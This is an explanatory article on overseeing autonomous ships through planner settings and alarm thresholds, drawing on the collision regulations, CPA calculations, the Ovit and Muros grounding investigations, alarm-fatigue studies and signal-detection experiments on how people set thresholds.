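# Overseeing autonomous ships through their settings: safety margins, alarm thresholds and goals

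## Ships, collision rules and the settings an operator can change

An autonomous ship has systems that can carry out some navigation decisions without a person commanding each one. Regulators call it a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS). In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for these ships. The code, printed in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), is voluntary for now and covers any cargo ship that can work independently of people "to a varying degree". A ship with a full crew can qualify if autonomous or remotely operated technology supplements or replaces something the crew would otherwise do, but more automation on the bridge is not enough by itself.

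Many designs put the people ashore in a remote operation centre, a control room from which they supervise or control one or more ships. According to the IMO, as reported in PortCalls' *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances*, the number of fully crewless or remotely operated ships remains limited, but more and more are successfully tested.

The operator of an autonomous ship may never steer it. They choose in advance how far away other ships should pass, how early the software must act, at what value an alarm sounds and where the ship is going. The software then chooses each turn and change of speed. It is an open question whether the operator can predict what the ship will do, and at what point guiding it through settings stops being safe.

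### Four ways to influence a ship

In this arrangement, which engineers call supervisory control, a person sets goals and limits and watches while a machine performs the actions. The term is most closely associated with Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In his account, the operator gives the computer instructions from time to time and receives information back, while the computer uses sensor readings to control the actuators from moment to moment.

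Suppose a supervised ship is closing on another that approaches from the side. The operator can take the controls and order a turn. Alternatively, the planner, the software that chooses a course and speed to avoid collision and grounding, can propose a turn for the operator to approve or reject. The operator can also change a setting, such as the distance at which other ships should pass, so that the planner works out a different turn, or move the route a few miles west so that the two ships never meet.

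When operators intervene by rejecting a planned manoeuvre or taking direct control, they are responding to a particular encounter that they can see on the screen. A setting applies to every later encounter, and the person who chose it has never seen most of these and could only guess at the weather and traffic. A route also affects every later encounter, but people usually choose it for reasons unrelated to other ships.

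Huang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *A ship collision avoidance system for human-machine cooperation during collision avoidance*, list what an operator can do with a planner's output: accept it, switch to manual control, change the function the planner uses to rank its options, choose from several safe manoeuvres, or test a manoeuvre of their own. The options available depend on what the planner displays. If it offers only one safe manoeuvre, the operator can only accept or reject it. Huang and colleagues point out that if the system has only a switch between automatic and manual control, an operator who takes over has to analyse the encounter again from the beginning, find a way out and carry it out alone.

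### What the collision rules require

Everything the software does must comply with the COLREGs, the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea. The UK text is in the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *The Merchant Shipping (Distress Signals and Prevention of Collisions) Regulations 1996*.

Three rules cover encounters between power-driven ships in sight of one another, and a different rule applies in fog. Under Rule 13, a ship that comes up on another from more than 22.5 degrees behind its beam is overtaking and must keep clear until it is finally past. Under Rule 14, two ships meeting head-on or nearly head-on must each turn to starboard. Under Rule 15, when two ships cross, the one that has the other on its starboard side must keep out of the way and, if circumstances allow, avoid crossing ahead.

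The give-way ship has the duty to keep clear, and Rule 16 obliges it to take "early and substantial action". Rule 17 requires the other ship, called the stand-on ship, to hold its course and speed at first so that the give-way ship can predict its movement. As IMO's *Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, 1972 (COLREGs)* reproduces the rule, the stand-on ship may act once it becomes apparent that the other "is not taking appropriate action". It must act when the give-way ship can no longer prevent the collision by itself.

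The software therefore cannot use the same trigger for giving way and standing on. A trigger set early enough for giving way will make the ship turn when it is the stand-on ship and should still be holding its course.

Rules 7 and 8 apply to both ships. Under Rule 7, a ship must use all available means to judge whether a risk of collision exists, must not rely on scanty radar information, and must presume a risk if there is any doubt. One sign of risk is that the compass bearing of the approaching ship "does not appreciably change". Under Rule 8, action to avoid a collision must be positive, taken in ample time, and large enough for the other ship to notice by eye or radar, and it must result in passing at a safe distance. The rule discourages a series of small alterations. Under Rule 2, compliance with the rules does not excuse the owner, master or crew from taking any precaution that ordinary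 seamanship or the special circumstances demand, and a ship may need to depart from the other rules to avoid immediate danger.

None of these provisions gives "ample time" in minutes or "safe distance" in miles. In *COLREG 2*, a Swedish simulation study, Weber, Sanchez-Heres and Sjöblom (2023) call the rules "not value specific". The omission is useful on a crewed bridge because an officer can adapt to the situation. The officer accepts a closer pass in dense traffic, where there may be no alternative, and keeps well away from other vessels in the open ocean, where a close pass gains nothing. Heavy weather calls for earlier action, and perhaps a large tanker does too, while a fishing boat may call for a different manoeuvre.

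Practice at sea does not supply the missing number either. Weber and colleagues cite an analysis of thirteen days of ship tracks from Norwegian waters, in which ships began to manoeuvre on average 18 to 20 minutes before the closest point and passed at about 0.6 nautical miles, with a wide spread around both averages. The tracks also leave out visibility, sea state, planned routes and any radio conversation between the bridges, and some of the ships may have acted unsafely or broken the rules. A person who types a distance into a planner is therefore interpreting the law, whether or not they think of it that way, before the circumstances that the law refers to have arisen.

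### The closest point of approach

Most alarms and many planners turn "safe distance" and "ample time" into limits on two quantities. The closest point of approach (CPA) is the smallest distance there will be between two ships if both hold course and speed. The time to closest point of approach (TCPA) is the time left until they are that close. Distances below are in nautical miles (1,852 metres each), and a knot is one nautical mile an hour.

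Let r be the position of the other ship relative to own ship, and v the other ship's velocity minus own ship's velocity. After a time t the other ship is at r + vt, and the square of the distance between the two is

d² = |r|² + 2t(r · v) + t²|v|²

This is a parabola in t. Its lowest point lies where the slope, 2(r · v) + 2t|v|², equals zero, which gives

TCPA = −(r · v) / |v|²

and the CPA is the length of r + vt at that moment. A negative TCPA means that the ships have already passed and are drawing apart. If they share the same course and speed, v is zero, the distance never changes and there is no TCPA.

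Suppose own ship heads north at 15 knots. Another ship, 6 miles to the east and 6 miles to the north, heads west at 12 knots. In east and north coordinates, r = (6, 6) and v = (−12, 0) − (0, 15) = (−12, −15). So r · v = −162 and |v|² = 369, and the TCPA is 162/369 of an hour, or about 26 minutes. By then the other ship is 0.73 miles east and 0.59 miles south of own ship, so the CPA is about 0.94 miles.

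In this encounter, a CPA limit of 1.0 mile raises an alarm but a limit of 0.5 miles does not. The other ship is on own ship's starboard side, so if there is a risk of collision, Rule 15 makes own ship the give-way ship, and it should not cross ahead. If there is no risk, own ship may carry on, and it will cross the other ship's bow at a distance of 1.2 miles. A planner that defines risk by the CPA limit will therefore apply Rule 15 when the limit is 1.0 mile but not when it is 0.5 miles. Weber and colleagues remark that an officer may consider it safe to pass 1 mile ahead of another ship, so the smaller limit is not absurd. The bearing test in Rule 7 does not quickly settle whether there is a risk, because the other ship's compass bearing moves only from 45 to 48 degrees in the first eight minutes, and two competent officers could disagree about whether that change is appreciable.

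The TCPA limit sets when the alarm sounds. The distance between the ships is the square root of CPA² + (|v|τ)², where τ is the time left to the closest point of approach and |v| is the relative speed, here 19.2 knots. The table keeps the CPA limit at 1.0 mile. Its last column gives the turn to starboard that own ship would need when the alarm sounds to pass behind the other ship at a distance of 1.0 mile, on the generous assumption that it turns instantly and loses no speed.

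| TCPA limit | Distance when the alarm sounds | Turn needed to pass astern |
|---|---|---|
| 18 minutes | 5.8 miles | 33° |
| 12 minutes | 4.0 miles | 49° |
| 6 minutes | 2.1 miles | 95° |

An early manoeuvre can be smaller, as Weber and colleagues also observe, and the price of delay rises steeply.

The same geometry shows why a distance limit cannot replace the collision rules. At the 18-minute mark, the smallest turn that brings the CPA up to 1.0 mile is about one degree to port. This turn satisfies the setting but breaks Rule 15, because it takes own ship across the bow of the stand-on ship, and Rule 8, because it is too small for anyone on the other bridge to notice. A planner therefore needs the rules as separate constraints, and an operator who knows only the distance limit cannot tell which of these two very different turns the ship will make.

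These calculations treat the inputs as exact, but the measurements contain errors. The performance standard for radar tracking, a 2004 IMO document cited by Weber and colleagues, requires a CPA accurate to 0.3 miles with 95% probability, and accuracy can drop well below that when own ship moves in waves or the target manoeuvres. In the example, a true CPA of 0.94 miles could appear as anything from 0.64 to 1.24. If the errors follow a normal distribution, roughly one reading in three would be above the 1.0-mile limit and raise no alarm, although the true CPA is below it. The difference between settings of 0.9 and 1.0 mile is therefore well within the measurement error. Errors matter more at short distances, because a displayed CPA of 0.3 miles, about 560 metres, is compatible with a collision. Anyone who sets a limit that small needs a more accurate sensor than the standard guarantees, or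 a second one. Weber and colleagues note that most academic work on collision avoidance implicitly assumes perfect sensors.

A current that carries both ships equally cancels out of v and leaves the CPA unchanged, but it can still change which rule software applies. The COLREGs depend on a ship's heading and its movement through the water, while the automatic identification system (AIS), through which ships report themselves by radio, transmits speed and course over the ground. Weber and colleagues warn that in a cross-current, software using ground data may classify a head-on meeting as a crossing, so that one ship waits for the other when both should turn.

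Even with perfect data, CPA and TCPA would not show whether a ship can still avoid a collision. *Collision risk measure for triggering evasive actions of maritime autonomous surface ships* (Huang and van Gelder, 2020) distinguishes three things an officer needs to know: which ship is dangerous, when to pay attention to it, and when evasive action can wait no longer. CPA and TCPA help with only the first two because they depend solely on present courses and speeds. A nimble ferry and a loaded tanker in the same position therefore get the same alarm, even if only the ferry can still get clear. The usual method also assesses other ships one at a time, so it can miss cases where a ship could avoid each of three neighbours separately but not all three together. Huang and van Gelder instead propose measuring risk as the share of a ship's possible manoeuvres that would end in a collision. This share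 rises as room runs out and depends on how well the ship turns.

### The safety domain

A CPA limit amounts to a circle around the ship, but mariners keep more room in some directions than in others. Since the 1970s, researchers have used the term ship domain, or safety domain, for the area around a ship that a mariner or planner tries to keep free of other ships. Planners often use a lopsided ellipse, with more room ahead than astern and more to starboard than to port. Researchers have drawn the outline from recorded tracks, expert judgement or both. According to Weber and colleagues, no domain fits all cases, and most studies cover only small areas. A domain taken from recorded tracks is limited as a guide to action because it shows how close ships came, but not when they began to turn or by how much.

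The shape of a ship's domain can matter as much as its size. Suppose both ships in the worked example have the same domain, reaching 1.25 miles ahead, 0.75 to starboard, 0.5 to port and 0.25 astern. The other ship passes 1.2 miles off own ship's starboard side, which is outside own ship's domain, but own ship passes 1.2 miles ahead of the other, which is inside the other's domain. The software therefore finds a conflict only on the other ship, which ought to hold its course, and not on own ship, which Rule 15 would oblige to move.

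Manufacturers' suggested dimensions can be much smaller than these. Weber and colleagues worked mainly with Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM), a decision-support program that the marine technology company Wärtsilä was still developing. AIM's recommended domain for a small container ship in open water reached 0.37 miles ahead, 0.27 to starboard, 0.18 to port and 0.09 astern. All but the distance ahead are smaller than the 0.3-mile error that the radar standard permits.

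### The main kinds of setting

The trigger time, usually a TCPA, sets how long before the closest point of approach the planner must act and therefore, as the table showed, how hard the ship will have to turn. A longer trigger time is not always better, because radar and AIS data are poorer at long range, the other ship may be about to change course anyway, and the steering rules do not yet apply when the ships are far enough apart.

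Domain size sets the "safe distance" that the planner uses. In AIM the operator can enter the four distances by hand or choose a preset for open water, port or heavy traffic. A larger domain is probably the more cautious choice for a give-way ship with no other traffic nearby. On a stand-on ship, however, it can make the planner turn before Rule 17 allows it, and in a crowded strait there may be no course that keeps every other ship out of the domain.

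The software treats any water charted as shallower than the safety depth as closed to the ship. A deeper setting reduces the risk of grounding but leaves less room to avoid other vessels. Near a shoal, the starboard turn that Rule 14 requires may lead into water that the operator's setting has closed.

Route priority governs how firmly the planner keeps to the planned track when another ship is in the way, and how soon it returns to the track afterwards. In some planners it is a weight in the objective function. It is the setting an operator is most likely to change for commercial reasons, to save fuel or keep to a timetable, but it also affects how the ship behaves towards others.

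An alarm threshold is the value at which a system warns or calls a person. It does not steer the ship, though it often uses the same two quantities, CPA and TCPA, as the planner's own trigger. If nobody is watching the screen, a person gets involved in the encounter only when the alarm goes off. That happens too late if the threshold is too tight, and constantly if it is too wide. Huang and van Gelder report that officers usually turn off simple CPA alarms in dense waters, where they go off repeatedly.

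## Accidents in which alarm settings failed on crewed ships

Officers on crewed ships have set alarm thresholds for years, and investigators have documented accidents in which officers set them badly or switched the alarms off. Much of this record concerns the electronic chart display and information system (ECDIS), a computer that plots the ship's position on an official chart and warns of shallow water ahead. Many ships use it instead of paper charts.

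The groundings of the tanker Ovit in 2013 and the cargo ship Muros in 2016 show the problem in detail. On both ships, an officer steered by adjusting the heading on the autopilot, and the chart system's settings affected only whether that officer got a warning. The UK Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) investigated both accidents, and its *Report on the investigation of the grounding of Ovit* (2014) explains how the alarms work.

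### The limits behind the alarms

The safety contour is the depth line that separates safe water from potentially unsafe water. The officer works out its depth from the ship's draught (how deep the hull sits), its squat (how much deeper it sinks when moving) and, where necessary, the tide. The system can use only the depth lines on the chart. If the officer enters 15 metres and the chart has a line every 10 metres, the system uses the 20-metre line. If the officer enters nothing, it uses 30 metres, as IMO's performance standard prescribes. The officer also sets a separate value, the safety depth, and the system shows soundings shallower than this in bold. Ovit's system also set off a grounding alarm when the charted depth under the ship fell below the safety depth.

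The system warns the officer before the ship reaches the safety contour by checking a look-ahead zone, a sector in front of the bow that the officer defines by an angle and a time. The alarm goes off when this zone touches the contour. With settings of 50 degrees and 5 minutes, the zone for a ship making 12 knots extends one nautical mile ahead and 25 degrees to each side of the bow. The time setting works like a TCPA limit, but for a fixed hazard instead of another ship.

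The cross-track limit is the distance the ship may stray from its planned route before an alarm goes off. The system also uses a distance on each side of the track when it checks a new route for charted dangers. IMO's standard requires alarms for crossing the safety contour and for leaving the route.

The radar alarm sounds when a tracked ship's CPA and TCPA are both below the limits the officer has entered. Chart systems that receive AIS data can also display each ship's CPA and TCPA.

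### Ovit on the Varne Bank

Ovit ran onto the Varne Bank, a shoal in the Dover Strait, on 18 September 2013 while carrying 9,500 tonnes of vegetable oil from Rotterdam to Brindisi. Working unsupervised, the third officer had planned a route that passed directly over the bank, and the master had not checked it. The chief officer, who had the watch, used the chart system only to see how far the ship was from the planned route.

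MAIB reconstructed the approach in a simulator, using two chart systems from other makers. One used Ovit's settings and the other used the best display available. The times at which the ship crossed each depth come from that reconstruction.

| Time (UTC) | Event | What reached the chief officer |
|---|---|---|
| 02:51 | Ovit crosses the 30-metre contour and continues safely | No sound |
| 04:11 | Ovit's projected track enters the coastguard's alert zone around the bank | Nothing, because the operator ashore cancels the alarm |
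| 04:17 | Ovit crosses the 30-metre contour again | Almost certainly no contour alarm |
| 04:27 | Ovit passes over a charted depth of 13 metres | A grounding alarm on the display, without sound |
| 04:34 | Ovit stops on the bank | The same silent alarm |
| 04:53 | The chief officer zooms in on the chart and realises that the ship is aground | A radio call from the coastguard four minutes earlier |

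Ovit's safety contour was set to 30 metres, the factory default. Under the company's manual, officers were to add squat to draught and multiply by 1.5, which for Ovit gave (7.9 + 1) × 1.5 = 13.35 metres. With that setting, the display would have used the 20-metre line on the chart. At 30 metres, the display marked as unsafe a lot of water that Ovit could cross safely, and MAIB concluded that the officers had probably come to ignore such crossings as routine.

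The cross-track limit was 0.00 miles, so any deviation triggered the alarm. The system's log was full of these alarms, which carried no information. A sensible limit would not have helped much, since the planned route led over the bank.

The look-ahead zone was a reasonable size, at 50 degrees and 15 minutes, but the option to display and highlight dangers was set to "never". As MAIB described the system, the audible alarm should still have worked with that setting, but MAIB found it almost certain that "never" had disabled the compulsory contour alarm altogether. An officer who chose it to tidy the screen would have had little reason to expect this.

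The speaker would not have sounded in any case, because the communications port that carried the alarm signal to it was misconfigured, perhaps since installation or perhaps because someone had changed it later. The officers knew that the alarm made no sound but had not reported the defect. The function that loads the most suitable chart was also off, so they were using a 1:350,000 chart although a 1:45,000 one was on board.

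With a contour of 20 metres, the display showed much more clearly where the safe water was. The effect of a working contour alarm is less certain. With the contour left at 30 metres and a 15-minute zone, the alarm would have sounded at about 04:02, half an hour before the grounding. It would also have sounded at about 02:36, soon after the chief officer came on watch, for a crossing that turned out to be harmless. An alarm set to the 20-metre contour would probably have given him less time, but he would have had more reason to take it seriously.

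The coastguard ashore also had an alarm, which sounded when a ship's projected track entered the zone around the bank. The operator could choose "acknowledge", which stopped the sound but left the ship's symbol flashing red and allowed the alarm to sound again if the ship itself entered the zone. Choosing "authorise", which was meant for ships able to cross the bank safely, cancelled the alarm entirely. An unsupervised trainee was on duty that night and chose "authorise" during a radio exchange with another ship. MAIB judged that a clear radio warning at that moment would have had a good prospect of preventing the accident. The coastguard later allowed only watch managers to choose "authorise".

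MAIB criticised both the crew and the equipment. The officers had completed a general ECDIS course and another on this model, but could not use it safely. The watch alarm, which sounds unless someone on the bridge resets it at intervals, was off, and the lookout saw the lights marking the bank but did not report them. On the ECDIS settings page, the safety contour was one of several fields that looked alike. The route-checking page had a warning at the top that the route was unsafe, but at the bottom were the words "no alarms", which referred to the system's input data. The investigators showed the page to Ovit's officers, who took these words to mean that the route had no hazards.

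### Muros on Haisborough Sand

Muros had the same make and model of chart system. On the night of 3 December 2016 it was carrying fertiliser from Teesport in north-east England to Rochefort in France. The master asked the second officer to change the route just as she took over the watch at midnight. She dragged several waypoints westward on the screen, and the new line crossed Haisborough Sand, off the Norfolk coast. Muros drew more than 6 metres, but the charted depth over the central part of the bank was well under 5 metres and the tide added only 1.2 metres.

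MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the grounding of Muros* (2017) explains why two checks failed to expose the mistake. While scanning the new route, the second officer noticed that it seemed to pass close to another shoal, Cross Sand. She zoomed in, and the system loaded a more detailed chart, which showed that the route was more than a mile clear. When the route also looked close to Haisborough Sand, she assumed the same was true there and did not zoom in. The system also checked the route automatically when she saved it, and listed more than 3,000 warnings for the whole voyage, including the correct one. She assumed most came from the harbour approaches and closed the window.

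MAIB entered the same route into the same model of chart system ashore and varied the settings to find out when the remaining alarm, the contour alarm, would work. An officer would hear it only if three conditions held at once, and none of them held on Muros.

| Condition | State on Muros |
|---|---|
| The look-ahead zone is on | Off, with the settings locked behind a password |
| The safety depth is at least as deep as the safety contour | 7 metres against 8.5 metres |
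| The sound is on | Off, through software that normally only service engineers use |

Turning on the look-ahead zone alone would not have given an officer a contour alarm. If the officer had also corrected the depths, the alarm would have appeared on the screen, but without sound. The safety contour itself was set to a reasonable value of 8.5 metres, which was more than 2 metres deeper than the draught and selected the 10-metre line on the chart. Someone who saw that value could have wrongly concluded that the ship had a depth alarm.

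According to the operator's manual, the safety depth must not be less than the safety contour, but the software accepted a smaller value. MAIB ran similar tests on four systems from other makers. Some rejected a safety depth shallower than the contour, one had a single field for both values, and some did not allow the officer to turn off the look-ahead zone. Other approved products therefore already prevented some of the combinations of settings that disabled the alarm on Muros.

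Muros crossed the 10-metre line at about 02:18 and grounded at 02:48. The look-ahead zone was set to 10 minutes, so if it had been working, it would have given an alarm at around 02:08, about 40 minutes before the grounding. The second officer was awake then, because she was adjusting the autopilot, but she may have dozed off later. The watch alarm was on and set to 3 minutes, but the lookout sat closer to the button and routinely reset it, so the alarm could show only that somebody on the bridge was awake.

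MAIB could not determine who had disabled the sound or locked the settings, or when. The officers reportedly did not know the password, and saw the lack of alarms as an advantage.

### Why officers silence their alarms

The Muros report compares the accident with the Ovit grounding and three others that had similar features. CFL Performer ran onto Haisborough Sand in 2008 with no look-ahead zone set. CSL Thames grounded off western Scotland in 2011 after the officer turned to avoid another vessel and did not notice that the new course led into shallow water. Its chart system displayed a grounding alarm, but someone had disconnected the sound, and the officer was not watching the screen. The ferry Commodore Clipper struck a rocky shoal off Guernsey in 2014. Its company had allowed the fleet to turn off the audible alarms after masters complained that the constant noise distracted the bridge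 teams.

The five ships carried chart systems from four makers, so the problem does not come from one badly designed product. But accident reports cover only ships that had accidents, so they do not show how many others sail with silent alarms and arrive safely.

MAIB and its Danish counterpart, the Danish Maritime Accident Investigation Board (DMAIB), therefore investigated whether the accidents were typical of the industry. They interviewed 155 ECDIS users and, between February and July 2018, made observations aboard 31 ships of various types on voyages in European waters. In a joint statement in the Department for Transport's *MAIB and DMAIB Report* (2021), the heads of the two agencies concluded that frequent false alarms had eroded confidence in the warnings, and that "most operators disabled the alarms or ignored alerts". Because the study relied on interviews and observation, it is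 much better evidence that these practices are common than of the exact percentage of operators who follow them.

DMAIB's *ECDIS Application and Usability*, which reports the joint study, traces much of the problem to the charts. Voyage planners complained most often that they could not define safe water with the safety contour. Suppose a ship needs 12 metres of water and enters a channel dredged to 15, on a chart with depth lines at 10 and 20 metres. If the officer enters 12, the system uses the 20-metre line and shows the whole channel as unsafe. If the officer enters 10, it shows the channel as safe, but also water between 10 and 12 metres deep, where the ship would ground. No setting can mark the 12-metre limit, because the chart has no line at that depth.

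The system and the company's rules can also be causes. Some charted objects trigger alarms whatever the settings. Menus are complicated, and manufacturers use different words for the same function. A third officer on a ferry told the investigators that he had searched the manual for "guard zone", a common name for the look-ahead zone, and found nothing because the term on his system was "lookahead". Some companies prescribe fixed settings, which give officers a consistent starting point but do not suit every stretch of water.

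The chart system also raises the most alerts when it is only a secondary check. In a narrow buoyed channel with a pilot on board, hazards are close on every side, but the bridge team is looking out of the window. According to DMAIB, officers respond by either disabling the sound or accepting each alert without investigating it, and both habits defeat the purpose of the alarms.

Disabling or disregarding alarms makes less sense in open or coastal waters, where alarms are rarer and a lone officer may not be looking at the screen. DMAIB found it difficult to understand why officers did so there too. One likely reason is that settings persist. Someone turns the sound off for a harbour approach and nobody turns it back on, or the settings are locked and the officers on board cannot change them, as on Muros.

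DMAIB also cites a 2019 survey by the marine insurer Shipowners, in which 45% of respondents agreed that crews silence alarms without investigating them. Third officers agreed most often (60%) and chief officers least often (41%). The insurer asked whether this happens, so the figures do not measure how often the respondents do it themselves.

All five accidents were groundings, so they bear on collision alarms only by analogy. Officers certainly switch off collision alarms too, since Huang and van Gelder describe them doing so with CPA alarms in dense traffic. They may use the numbers differently, however. Nearly all the users in the British and Danish study regarded radar tracking as their main tool for avoiding collisions, but some also seemed to accept the CPA and TCPA calculated from AIS without question. DMAIB attributed this to the data usually being accurate and to users forgetting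 where the numbers came from.

### How often alarms sound

The newest measurements are in *Effective alarm management in the maritime industry* (2026) by Lloyd's Register, a classification society, which sets technical standards for ships and checks that they meet them. Researchers analysed more than 40 million alarm events from 11 ships. The data cover over 2,000 days, according to MarineLink's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea* (2026).

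Guidelines from other industries recommend fewer than 30 alarms an hour. Fewer than half the ships the researchers studied met this benchmark, according to Professional Mariner's *New report details practical steps to reduce alarm overload*. Cruise ships had up to 2,600 alarms a day, an average of 108 an hour. The highest peak was 4,691 alarms in ten minutes, or nearly eight a second, which is too fast for anyone to read. On ships that leave the engine room unattended, alarms disrupted 63% of rest periods. Crews silenced alarms without acknowledging them, and some physically bypassed the alarm circuits.

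Engine-room machinery produces a large share of a ship's alarms, so these totals do not measure how often chart system or radar alarms sound for the officer on watch. Lloyd's Register's earlier study, *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (2024), which drew on 65 watchkeeping officers from 15 ships, is a more useful source on bridge alarms. MarineLink reports that these peaked at 74 an hour, about one every 49 seconds, in a situation that demanded high concentration from the navigating officers. Some types of ship averaged 2,500 machinery alarms a day.

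Bridge alarms per hour rose over nearly two decades by 197% in the open sea, 70% in coastal waters and 6% in confined waters, according to NAFSGreen, a shipping news site. The open-sea increase weakens the idea that officers can safely leave the sound on there because it will seldom bother them, though the rate may have started very low.

Officers therefore have good reason to find alarms a burden. The rates do not show that any particular threshold is wrong, because a ship can generate hundreds of alarms from faulty sensors or from one fault that sets off many others. Lloyd's Register says most of the alarms have little operational value and modest engineering changes can produce a real improvement.

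### Poor practice by crews and poor design by makers

MAIB's report on Ovit focused mainly on the crew's failings, describing a dysfunctional ship, a master who gave too little leadership, and officers whose knowledge of the system was wholly inadequate. The evidence for this is strong. The company's manual required the officers to keep the alarms on and gave the formula for the safety contour. A better chart was available at the press of a button, and the page for checking routes would have warned them of the bank. On Muros, too, the second officer knew she could check a single leg of the route to avoid the 3,000 warnings, but she preferred to check by eye.

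In its Muros report, MAIB noted that its earlier investigations had concentrated on operators' ability to use ECDIS, but argued that the continued switching-off of automatic functions pointed to wider problems in the design. ECDIS could then "hinder rather than assist safe navigation". MAIB also suggested that makers had built the first generation of systems mainly to satisfy IMO's performance standards, with too little attention to their users.

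Training offers a partial test of the two explanations. None of CFL Performer's officers had any ECDIS training. The insurer West P&I's *The use of ECDIS Alarms* points out that CSL Thames's officers had taken a general course but none on their own ECDIS model. The officers of Ovit and Muros had taken both. If ignorance were the main cause of the failures, training should have prevented them, but it did not on these two ships. The sample contains only accidents, so training may have prevented groundings on other ships. The quality of the training also mattered, since Ovit's master attended the course with junior officers and was too embarrassed to ask questions.

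Poor design explains why the alarms were off better than poor practice does. Crews with different nationalities, training and equipment ended up with much the same silent system, and on Commodore Clipper the decision came from the company's office. Poor practice is the better explanation for why nothing else stopped the ships, since an unchecked route is dangerous with or without an alarm. The design failures are more worrying for anyone who wants to supervise a ship through its settings, because a diligent officer can check a route but would have needed MAIB's bench tests to discover how the depth values and the look-ahead zone on Muros interacted.

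Inspectors also missed the bad settings. An oil-industry inspection of Ovit ten days before the grounding found an out-of-date book and a faulty compass repeater, but not the silent alarm. Muros passed two audits of its navigation procedures in the year of its accident.

### What bridge alert management was meant to repair

Shipowners added radar, chart systems, autopilots and echo sounders to the bridge one at a time, each with its own alarm sounds and its own way of indicating urgency. In 2010 IMO adopted a standard for bridge alert management that was meant to unify how these alerts were prioritised, presented and handled. According to the passage DMAIB quotes, the standard's main purpose is to help the bridge team recognise an abnormal situation, find the origin of errors and decide what to do.

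The ranking determines how much noise an alert may make. According to guidance for navigators from ADMIRALTY (2026), the UK Hydrographic Office's brand for charts and publications, a red alert comes with an audible alarm. Orange warnings flash and repeat their sound at intervals of 15 seconds to 5 minutes. Yellow cautions are silent and indicate conditions that the team should know about but need not yet act on.

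Ranking alerts on a common scale addresses the complaint that trivial alerts are as loud as serious ones, but it does not correct the limits that trigger them. With Ovit's contour set at 30 metres, a properly ranked contour alarm would have sounded with high priority in harmless water. Ranking also does not add depth lines that are missing from a chart.

In a separate reform to reduce the number of alerts, the International Hydrographic Organization, which sets the standards for electronic charts, specified more narrowly which charted objects should trigger an alarm. Existing systems had to adopt the new rules from September 2017, and MAIB expected fewer alarms as a result. When the British and Danish investigators went aboard ships the following year, the number of alerts was still ECDIS users' main annoyance.

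## Experiments with people who choose their own alarm thresholds

The officers of Ovit and Muros had confusing menus, silent speakers and, on Muros, settings locked behind a password, so their accidents do not show how well people would choose a threshold if the equipment worked and the choice were simple. Psychologists and engineers have studied that choice in the laboratory, mostly with students and tasks unrelated to ships.

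### Signal detection theory

Most of this research uses signal detection theory, a mathematical treatment of yes-or-no decisions that dates from the 1940s. A detector measures something and raises an alarm when the measurement passes a threshold. An alarm is a hit if there is a real danger and a false alarm if there is not. Silence is a miss if there is a danger and a correct rejection if there is not.

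Dangerous and harmless cases produce overlapping measurements, so no threshold can eliminate both misses and false alarms. The theory usually treats the two sets of measurements as normal distributions with the same spread. The detector's sensitivity, d′, is the distance between their averages in standard deviations. A better sensor raises d′. Moving the threshold leaves d′ unchanged and reduces one kind of error while increasing the other. On a radar, a wide limit for the closest point of approach (CPA) counts as a low threshold because it produces many alarms.

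The best threshold depends on how rare danger is and what each error costs. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the standard formula. Let P be the share of cases that are dangerous, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. The alarm should then sound when a measurement is at least β* times as likely to come from a dangerous case as from a harmless one, where

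β* = ((1 − P) / P) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The rarer the danger, the higher the best threshold. The more a miss costs, the lower it is.

The following numbers are invented. A ship has 1,000 encounters, 10 of them dangerous, and an alarm with d′ = 2.9. The last column shows how bad a miss would have to be for each threshold to be the best choice.

| Harmless encounters that set off the alarm | Dangers caught | Number of false alarms | Alarms that are true | Best if one miss costs as much as |
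|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72% | 10 | 42% | 8 false alarms |
| 10% | 95% | 99 | 9% | 160 false alarms |
| 26% | 99% | about 255 | 4% | 1,000 false alarms |

If a miss is 160 times as bad as a needless look at the radar, no other threshold does better than the 10% one, even though more than nine in ten of its alarms are false and an officer could reasonably think it had been set badly. A collision is surely more than 1,000 times as bad as a needless look, and at a ratio of 1,000 the formula already produces an alarm in a quarter of all harmless encounters.

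The formula assumes that people respond to each alarm in the same way however many are false. Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021), in *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, give the example of a smoke alarm that detects the faintest trace of smoke. It goes off so often that people may start to ignore it, which could put them in more danger than a less sensitive alarm would. The best threshold for the detector alone can therefore be bad for the detector and the person together.

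### Thresholds in a simulated factory

*User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions* (Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, 2010) reports the most direct test of whether people choose alarm thresholds well. In the first experiment, 72 industrial engineering students in Israel ran a simulated production line. A detector showed red if a product was probably faulty and green if it was probably intact, and the student decided whether to make it. The colour was the only evidence about each product. Students set the detector's threshold by clicking on a bar and could move it after every ten products. After each decision they saw whether they had been right and how many points they had lost.

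The products came in batches of 40, with a fault rate of either 15% or 85%. In some batches students lost 120 points for a miss and 50 for a false alarm, and in others these penalties were reversed. Every student knew the fault rate and the penalties. A third had no other information. Another third also saw the hit rate and false-alarm rate that each threshold would give. The rest saw each threshold's predictive values, meaning the chance that a product was faulty after a red signal or intact after a green one.

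On average, the students moved the threshold in the right direction but not far enough. The experiment measured the threshold as the natural logarithm of β. On that scale, they should have moved it by about 3.5 when the fault rate changed, but they moved it by 1.9. When the costs changed, they should have moved it by about 1.7, but they moved it by less than 0.5. Psychologists call this "sluggish beta". Meyer and Kuchar list earlier studies that found it in people who read dental X-rays, inspected products or looked for military targets.

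Students who were shown predictive values adjusted their thresholds almost perfectly to the fault rate but barely to the costs. They still lost the fewest points, though only the difference from students without extra information was statistically significant. The table compares the measured losses with three calculated ones. The calculations use the experiment's costs and a d′ of about 2.5, derived from the hit and false-alarm rates that Botzer and colleagues report.

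| How the threshold was chosen | Points lost per product |
|---|---|
| The best threshold for each batch (calculated) | 5.0 |
| By students who saw predictive values | 8.7 |
| One neutral threshold, β = 1, for all batches (calculated) | 9.1 |
| By students who saw hit and false-alarm rates | 9.9 |
| By students without extra information | 11.8 |
| No detector, always assuming the likelier state (calculated) | 12.8 |

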